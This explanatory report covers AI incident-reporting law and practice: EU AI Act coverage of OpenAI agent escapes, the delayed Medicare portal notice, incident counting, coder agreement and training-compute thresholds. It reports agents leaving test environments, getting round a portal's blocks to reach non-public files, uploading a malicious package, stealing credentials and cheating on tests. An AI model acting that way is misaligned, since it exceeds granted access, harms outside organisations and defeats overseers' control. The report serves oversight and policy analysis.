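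OpenAI could also argue that the AI Act did not apply, because the Act exempts research and the models were still in testing. The breach involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased one, and OpenAI later attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model. Constantin noted in August that the EU's rules may not cover that model. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, also say that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

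The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Punto Informatico reports that another official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. The Act's preamble supports the Commission's position, since it refers to serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. But on the Commission's account, the duty depends on where an escaped model goes, so an otherwise identical escape that stayed within OpenAI's network would apparently fall outside the Act.

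### Where the AI Office's investigation stands

In Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), Commission officials said that OpenAI informed the Commission before making its role public, and that Anthropic did the same with its own incidents. Fischer and Presta say that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, says that both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The difference matters because a company that volunteers information has not conceded that the law required it to report. In both accounts, the AI Office found the material insufficient.

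The office then used its power to request information. For general-purpose models, such a request is legally binding. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. It issued its first requests on 29 August, and in October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches, including whether these breaches had affected EU-based organisations. On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its panel of scientific experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

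The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It also cites people familiar with the matter, who said formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported the same Commission position on 6 December. The AI Office is therefore investigating in the everyday sense, but the Commission has not opened formal proceedings or found any violation. A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

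The proceedings may not settle what counts as a serious incident. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The duty to assess risk is separate from the duty to report, so the Commission could win such a case without deciding whether OpenAI had to file a report.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how much the decision to report is left to the company. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as their own noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about this. But OpenAI sent no formal report about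 an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI may have had a good reason for treating the two cases differently, but outsiders can't tell from the definition what it was.

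### The Medicare portal and the length of a delay

An Australian case shows that the length of a reporting delay also depends on when the count starts. During another internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public medicine spending. A statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

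The government complained mainly about the delay. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts it at 84 days, from the agent's access on 18 June to OpenAI's notice on 10 September. OpenAI discovered the access only on 11 August, 30 days before it gave notice. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the access to 18 July instead of 18 June.

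| Starting point | Date | Days until notice on 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's access, according to TechRadar and Information Age | 18 June | 84 |
| Agent's access, according to KBIA | 18 July | 54 |
| OpenAI's discovery | 11 August | 30 |

The 84 days include two different failures. For the first 54, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, a monitoring problem that no reporting deadline could have fixed. For the other 30, it knew, or at least suspected, and had not told the government. A regulator that recorded only the total could not distinguish a company that detects incidents slowly from one that delays reporting them.

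If the American and European deadlines had covered this incident and started on 11 August, New York's and Illinois's 72 hours would have ended on 14 August, the Code's five days for a cybersecurity breach on 16 August, and California's 15 days on 26 August. OpenAI would have missed all of them. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". If California's period starts only when a developer has confirmed an incident, OpenAI might have met that deadline. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This supports starting the period when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and allowing an incomplete first report.

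OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws, and the agency took five days to pass it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 12 days after the email. A rule specifying the recipient and minimum contents of a report would have shortened these delays. The EU and state rules would not have helped Australia directly, because they require reports to European or American authorities, not to the foreign government whose website an agent has entered.

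### Proposed remedies

Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is harmed. They would also no longer require an event to involve "deception" or "loss of control", because both are hard to prove. An event would instead be reportable if it was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach would qualify on all three grounds. Arnold and Llerena would also let agencies refine the reporting criteria by regulation and demand details after a serious event. Their proposals also cover models that a company uses internally but has not released.

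California's recommendations of 18 November move in the same direction. The Government Operations Agency prepared them with a panel of four outside experts and consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown among the recommendations. CalMatters reports that they would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could reveal incidents that a company has chosen not to report.

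The proposed 48-hour deadline alone would have made no difference to the Hugging Face breach, because the breach fell outside the definition. The legislature's wording of the wider trigger is therefore important, especially whether it includes escapes that do no damage. If such escapes had been reportable, OpenAI might have had to report the ones it saw in late May, about six weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face.

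In August, OpenAI itself called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its proposal includes monitoring for potential serious incidents but does not expressly ask for a wider duty to report them. A developer can monitor its models closely and keep the results to itself, and the Medicare case shows that a developer may take a month to share what it finds.

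A wide trigger, however, could flood the recipient with reports. The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei considers that far too few. Arnold and Llerena recount that the evaluation organisation METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, a developer could generate thousands of reports in a week, and an official might easily miss the one that mattered. DseWiki presents a similar problem, since a rule would have to specify whether 3,103 agents on one website count as one incident or 3,103.

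Arnold and Llerena propose reserving urgent reports for the few severe events and letting developers report the rest periodically. Companies could anonymise and combine these periodic reports, and they could send a short notice first if preparing a full one would interfere with containing the incident. This would keep the volume down but omit useful details. Australia would have learned nothing about its portal from a quarterly total, and an anonymised report can't be linked to the model involved.

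The count of incidents in the California complaint suggests that the worry is exaggerated for breakouts, though not for cheating in general. A small team could have read reports on all of the roughly 80 alleged incidents, even if OpenAI had filed each one separately. A trigger limited to models entering outside systems without permission would cover Hugging Face and the Medicare portal but leave out most cheating on tests. Whether it would cover DseWiki is less clear, since agents filled that collaborative site with their own notes and only some of them tried to break in.

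## Counting and classifying the same events differently

Even if a law specified exactly which AI escapes developers must report, two firms could count the same events differently. One might report a week of escapes as a single incident and the other as forty. Firms whose totals match may still sort the incidents into different categories. Editors of the public incident collections have dealt with both problems for years, and researchers have begun to measure their effects.

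### One review, many possible counts

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar events. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, each one attempt by a model at one exercise. They found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the connection open.

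The three incidents involved six runs, because Anthropic counted four runs that attacked the same company as one incident. In another incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic counted this as one incident with one affected organisation, a security company whose credentials Claude stole and used. Another firm could have counted each run or each affected system separately.

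| Unit | Count in Anthropic's July review |
|---|---|
| Misunderstandings that left the internet connection open | 1 |
| Incidents | 3 |
| Organisations whose systems a model entered | 3 |
| Runs in which a model entered them | 6 |
| Systems that ran the malicious package | 15 |
| Targets that one model scanned while looking for a way in | About 9,000 |

The count also depends on which transcripts a firm searches. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed, which brought the total to four incidents across seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. The number of incidents rose by a third, but the rate fell from one in 47,000 runs to one in 120 million transcripts because Anthropic had changed the denominator. The count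 of four excludes any milder cases and one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of a Claude model.

A far larger number appeared in September, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. The figure came from unnamed sources and included both successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards. Some incidents occurred in tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

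Such a total is easy to reach, because the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Mills cites one Claude model that tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an exercise it could not otherwise complete. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior" that month, and California's complaint later alleged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents at the company. These figures may be consistent, since each counts something different. But nobody has published the definition behind the largest one, so it indicates little more than an order of magnitude.

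### Where an incident begins and ends

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes events that have no clear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component entered the process, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably record one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family. Disinformation campaigns are similar, because a single fake video may deserve its own entry while journalists mostly write about the whole campaign.

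Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public collections into one list of 9,001 incidents for *Whose Risks Count?*, so they needed a firm rule for counting. They treated one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as one incident, and assigned any later lawsuits, investigations and recalls to it. They counted separate events of the same kind separately. This rule works well for a car crash, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's four runs against one company were a continuous episode or four events.

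The AI Incident Database handles repetition by organizing its records at several levels, including reports and incidents. A *report* is a document about an event, usually a news article, rather than a form that a company files. An *incident* is the event itself. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, or between four and five reports per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's sample of 75 self-driving car incidents had 565 reports, more than seven each. Publicity would therefore distort a count of reports even more than a count of incidents.

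The third level is the *variant*. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines it as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Its hypothetical example is a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that misidentifies one person after another. Editors would investigate the first case fully and file the rest under it, each with its own number. If they researched every case from scratch, they would soon fall behind. The database also records *issues*, which are risks that have not yet led to a known harm and roughly correspond to the OECD's hazards.

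Under this scheme, Anthropic's four runs would probably count as one incident with three variants. The company's three incidents would remain separate, because each involved a different model. A regulator could then see how many distinct failures occurred and how often each recurred. But somebody has to decide whether two events have the same cause, which can be difficult. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of self-driving car accidents often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another.

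### How duplicates arise

The OECD's monitor relies on news stories. It groups articles about the same event within a rolling four-day window, so it may count an article published a week later as a new incident. Coverage of a death can continue for months or years, as relatives sue and journalists write longer pieces. The monitor also picks up stories that describe a pattern rather than an event.

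In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters by estimating the number of conversations with US users in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They searched the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database for matching entries, and made a separate estimate from OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT and data on chatbot use.

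| What was counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms described in those database entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind in the US | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Depending on the row, the problem rose by about two thirds, tripled, or grew sixfold, almost tenfold or at least 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold increase comes almost entirely from two of the 12 database entries. One concerns an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other an assessment of chatbot personas that appeared to promote harm. The OECD monitor's 77 entries cover fewer than 77 separate cases, and the database's 12 entries involve far more than 12 people.

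Even the last row does not show that chatbots became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which users sought help with such thoughts tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about 33%. The estimate assumes that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages.

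To remove duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to decide which records described the same incident. They told it to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong match erases an incident, whereas a missed match leaves a duplicate. That is sensible for a list meant to be complete, but a regulator tracking a trend may prefer to risk a few wrong matches to remove more duplicates.

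A mandatory regime would also produce duplicates. The EU's Code of Practice calls for regular updates, so a long investigation could easily result in five documents about one event.

### Measuring agreement

Once two firms have agreed on what the incidents are, they still have to categorise them. Researchers usually test a taxonomy by having people classify the same events independently and measuring how often they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of matching answers. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts that percentage for the matches expected by chance.

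Suppose two coders each sort the same 100 incident reports into "serious" and "not serious".

| | Coder B: serious | Coder B: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: serious | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: not serious | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 reports, so raw agreement is 90%. But each coder calls only 10% of reports serious. If they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would say "serious" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of reports and "not serious" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. They would therefore agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they actually achieve:

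κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 90% agreement is high mainly because most of the reports are plainly not serious. Of the 15 reports that at least one coder called serious, the coders agree on only five. If half of all the reports were serious and the coders still disagreed on ten, with each calling five of those serious, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Serious incidents will presumably be a small minority in any broad reporting regime, so regulators should be wary of raw agreement percentages.

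The two coders also report ten serious incidents each, but only five incidents appear on both lists. An authority that compared only the totals would conclude that the coders were applying the category identically. The disagreement may do little damage to an annual statistic, but it matters much more if the authority investigates every serious incident, because half the cases it investigates would depend on which coder's list it used.

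### What studies of AI incidents have found

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test with human coders. It classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Two team members coded the incidents independently, and the team measured agreement on a random sample of 150 before the coders discussed their differences. For harms and causes, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. By convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones.

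The coders' agreement was 0.73 on the category of harm and 0.67 on the cause. Because 0.67 is at the lower limit, Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about causes as provisional. The coders had most trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, and breaches of social norms from breaches of rules.

One case in the study shows why causes are hard to classify. An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The study allows one main cause per incident, so it records this one as a reliability failure of the system and lists the lack of a human check before the armed response only as a contributing factor. Another coder, especially one who worked for the detector's manufacturer, could easily have reversed the two.

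*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) describes a much smaller trial of its taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three people who had helped write the taxonomy each tagged the same five incidents. Their average agreement was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that coders share by the number that any of them used, and does not correct for chance. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was lower, at about 0.55. The people disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

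Language models have since done considerably better. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label all 9,001 of their incidents, and its kappa against a human coder on 100 of them was 0.92. Their codebook probably helped, because it gives an ordered list of rules for close calls. For example, it puts wrong information that misleads someone in one category and a wrong action, such as an agent deleting files, in another. A smaller Claude model also independently labelled a tenth of the incidents, but agreement between two models from the same company is weaker evidence than agreement with a person, since the models may share biases.

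| Source | What coders classified | Who classified it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | Two people, 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Cause of failure | Two people, 150 incidents | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Two people, 150 incidents | Kappa 0.58 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Security incident tags | Three people, 5 incidents | Jaccard 0.71 |
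| Allmendinger and colleagues | All labels together | A model and a person, 100 incidents | Kappa 0.92 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Type of risk | Two models, a tenth of incidents | Kappa 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Paeth and colleagues | Harm (CSET) and technical cause (GMF) | Human annotators | No figure given |

The last row covers the two best-known taxonomies in the AI Incident Database. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed a framework that separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) classifies what a system was for, how it worked and the technical reasons it failed. As of 2024, editors had applied the CSET framework to 214 of the more than 750 incidents and GMF to 188.

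Paeth and colleagues say that repeated work on CSET's definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators' cultural and personal experiences differ. They do not say how much variation remained. GMF's annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and record their reasons. Later readers can use these records to check a doubtful label, but the records do not show how often annotators agree.

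The MIT AI Incident Tracker avoids the shortage of annotators by using a language model to sort incidents into the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Abraham and colleagues used a tool of this kind to classify all 1,200 incidents then in the database. The high agreement that Allmendinger and colleagues found is encouraging because they used the same 24 categories, but they wrote their own instructions and used their own models, so their figures do not validate the tracker's labels.

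None of these studies had companies classify their own incidents. The coders shared a codebook, read the same documents and had nothing to gain from either answer. Companies under a reporting duty would each see different evidence and might face a fine, so they would probably agree less often. But they would know more about the cause of an incident than a coder working only from news articles.

High agreement between coders doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and it reclassified their behaviour as misaligned. It also said it had relied too heavily on what the models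 claimed to believe. Two coders who read only the July account might have agreed perfectly on a category that Anthropic later abandoned.

### Whether one taxonomy is enough

Public collections classify incidents in several ways. *Not My Voice!* (2024) describes how the OECD sorts harms by type, severity, scope and geographic scale, while the AIAAIC Repository divides its entries into systems, incidents, issues and data and also uses 15 categories of risk. Sidhu and colleagues argue that such variety can be useful. Conflicting legal definitions cause problems because they determine who has to report, but taxonomies can describe different aspects of the same event. In the Baltimore case, a taxonomy of harms would record a student's loss of liberty, which a civil rights lawyer would want to know, and a taxonomy of causes would record that a detector misread an image, which an engineer would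 want to know. Both labels are correct.

This is a good argument against forcing every incident into one set of categories, but it doesn't apply when two firms answer the same question on different scales or use one word in two senses. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of its AI systems as "deployers" of that system. Allmendinger and colleagues identify deployers by the EU AI Act's definition instead of relying on the database's field. If some firms filled in such a field using one meaning and some using the other, nobody could add up the results.

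The width of the categories also affects the results. Allmendinger and colleagues measured the share of incidents that involved a type of risk the company had never mentioned in its filings to US investors. For harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem, the share was 98% with 24 narrow categories but 58% with seven broad ones. The broad categories group these harms with risks that companies do mention, such as inaccurate chatbot output. For system failures, the share was 33% either way. A regulator could let firms use any broad categories they liked if each report also included the narrow ones, because splitting a broad category later requires going back to the original events, while merging narrow ones does not.

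## How a large training run is defined and counted

The state laws on critical safety incidents apply only to frontier models, and a model is a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer therefore has to calculate this total before it can say whether an incident is reportable. Competent engineers can get different totals for the same model, because the laws don't fully specify which operations to count and several of the inputs are estimates.

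### Operations and how to estimate them

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. California's law also counts operations on whole numbers. A total in FLOP measures the amount of computation, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

Developers usually estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it produces a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each parameter and with the inputs to each layer of the model. Each of those two calculations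 also takes about two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes four and the whole cycle six. For P parameters and D training tokens, the total C is therefore:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them P should be the number of *active* parameters.

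A developer with good hardware records can instead multiply the number of chips (N), the seconds they ran (L), each chip's peak speed (H) and the share of that peak the chips actually reached (U):

C = N × L × H × U

The guidelines apply this formula to an unnamed model with 1 billion parameters, which took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The 50% is an assumption, and the total changes in proportion to it.

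### The thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | The model is probably a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model has systemic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | 10^26 | Safety duties for the largest systems can apply |

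The EU's compute thresholds are rebuttable. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, even if its training took 10^24 operations. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. A model below 10^25 still has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The states' threshold is fixed, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

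The EU's numbers may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission may also have reissued them. In July, Mayer Brown still put the lowest threshold at 10^23.

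### What belongs in the total

Under SB 53's one sentence on counting, the total includes computing power for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers or actions.

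The Commission's guidelines are far more detailed. Under them, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has published its own voluntary guidance, *Measuring Training Compute*.

| Activity | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
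| Pretraining, the first and usually largest run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | No separate rule |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model to distil from | Does not count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate reward model | Does not count | Not mentioned | Does not count unless trained jointly |
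| Discarded experiments and branches | Do not count if only people learn from them | Not mentioned | Do not count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Permitted error | 30% of the estimate | None stated | Approximations that change the total by under 5% |

**Synthetic data** is text or other material that a model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100. They exempt publicly accessible synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data. Read literally, this exemption would let a developer reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, estimates that synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of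 the pretraining compute budget, but describes phi-4 as an extreme case.

In reinforcement learning, a model may produce many attempts at a task for each update to its parameters. The guidelines do not mention these attempts, but the attempts probably count, since they are private data that the model generated for its own training.

How to count **failed and restarted runs** is partly a matter of interpretation. Developers save copies of a model during training and, after a crash, resume from the latest copy. The operations up to that copy count towards the total because they shaped the final model, but the work lost in the crash probably doesn't. If a developer abandons a run and starts again from scratch, the guidelines appear to exclude the first run, because nothing from it carried over except what the staff learnt. But the abandoned run can still make the company a frontier developer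 in California. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that starting to train a frontier model is enough.

**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". It takes computation to train the teacher, produce the teacher's outputs and train the student. The guidelines exclude the teacher's training, but their rule on synthetic data suggests that producing its outputs counts. The excluded part can be by far the largest. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A company could therefore train a teacher with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house and sell a student trained with a tenth as many. Under California law, the teacher would be a frontier model, but the student sold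 to the public apparently would not.

**Changes by another company** follow a separate rule in the EU. When the original provider modifies its own model, it adds the new operations to the running total. Another company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes take more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original total, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

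The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, but smaller ones can still transform a model. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into R1-Zero, which raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%. This used about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. If another company had done this to DeepSeek's model, the one-third rule would not have made that company a provider.

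SB 53 does not specify whether the "preceding foundation model" must be the developer's own. If the computing operations used to train the original model count for anyone who modifies it, a university that briefly fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model becomes a frontier developer. Hardly anyone who modifies a model would qualify if those operations count only for the company that performed them. The legislature probably did not intend to cover the university, but the wording allows it.

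### A run just under the line

Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

A pretraining run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations is 4% below the states' threshold and nearly ten times the EU's. If reinforcement learning then adds 10%, the total reaches 1.056 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model under the states' laws. A developer that stopped counting at the end of pretraining would wrongly conclude that those laws did not cover it.

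Synthetic data can have the same effect under the EU's method. Suppose 2 trillion of the 40 trillion tokens came from a private model of the same size, and the developer generated ten tokens for each one it kept. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so 20 trillion tokens take 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Even without reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.12 × 10^26. In California, the developer could leave out the operations used to generate the data, since the law doesn't mention synthetic data, and report 9.6 × 10^25.

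Measurement error matters as much as the choice of what to count. With the EU's 30% margin, an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 operations covers a range from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. This makes no difference in the EU, where the whole range is far above the 10^25 threshold, but the range includes the states' threshold of 10^26. The hardware formula is also sensitive to small errors. 50,000 H100 chips running for 56 days perform about 9.6 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, but more than 10^26 at 42%. Even with the Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance, the range around 9.6 × 10^25 extends past 10^26.

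### Estimates from inside and outside

Developers usually keep their compute totals secret, so outsiders have to infer them from clues about hardware, prices and model size. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group does this for its public database, which also records its confidence in each estimate. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the generation of synthetic data. Its figure for a model could therefore be well below the one the provider sends to the Commission, even if both are correct.

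In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

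In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, revised one of them. Nesov had estimated that the first training of the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming that Anthropic used a low-precision number format, in which an H100 works twice as fast. Nesov now suspects that Anthropic used a more precise format and about half as much hardware as first assumed, which would cut the estimate to a quarter, or about 7.5 × 10^25. The EU and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally regardless of precision, so guessing the wrong format can by itself put an outsider's estimate off by a factor of two.

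Regulators have little means of checking what developers report. *Flop around and find out* points out that the EU's and California's thresholds depend entirely on those reports. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, commissioned by the European Commission, examines how an authority might verify declared training runs and detect undeclared ones.

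### What the disclosure means for coverage

Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer, and so still has company-wide duties such as protecting whistleblowers. Kaplan said that *most* of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 operations, which implies that at least one was not, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Nesov thinks the exceptions are the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and perhaps Opus 5.5.

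Incident reporting, by contrast, depends on the model. All four parts of California's definition of a critical safety incident require a frontier model. If a Claude model below the threshold escaped its developer's control and killed someone, the death would not be reportable under SB 53, even though Anthropic is a frontier developer. The same accident could be reportable if the model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train but not if it took 9 × 10^25.

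The gap could widen. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, even without deliberately slowing its research. A new company that did this would have no duties under SB 53.

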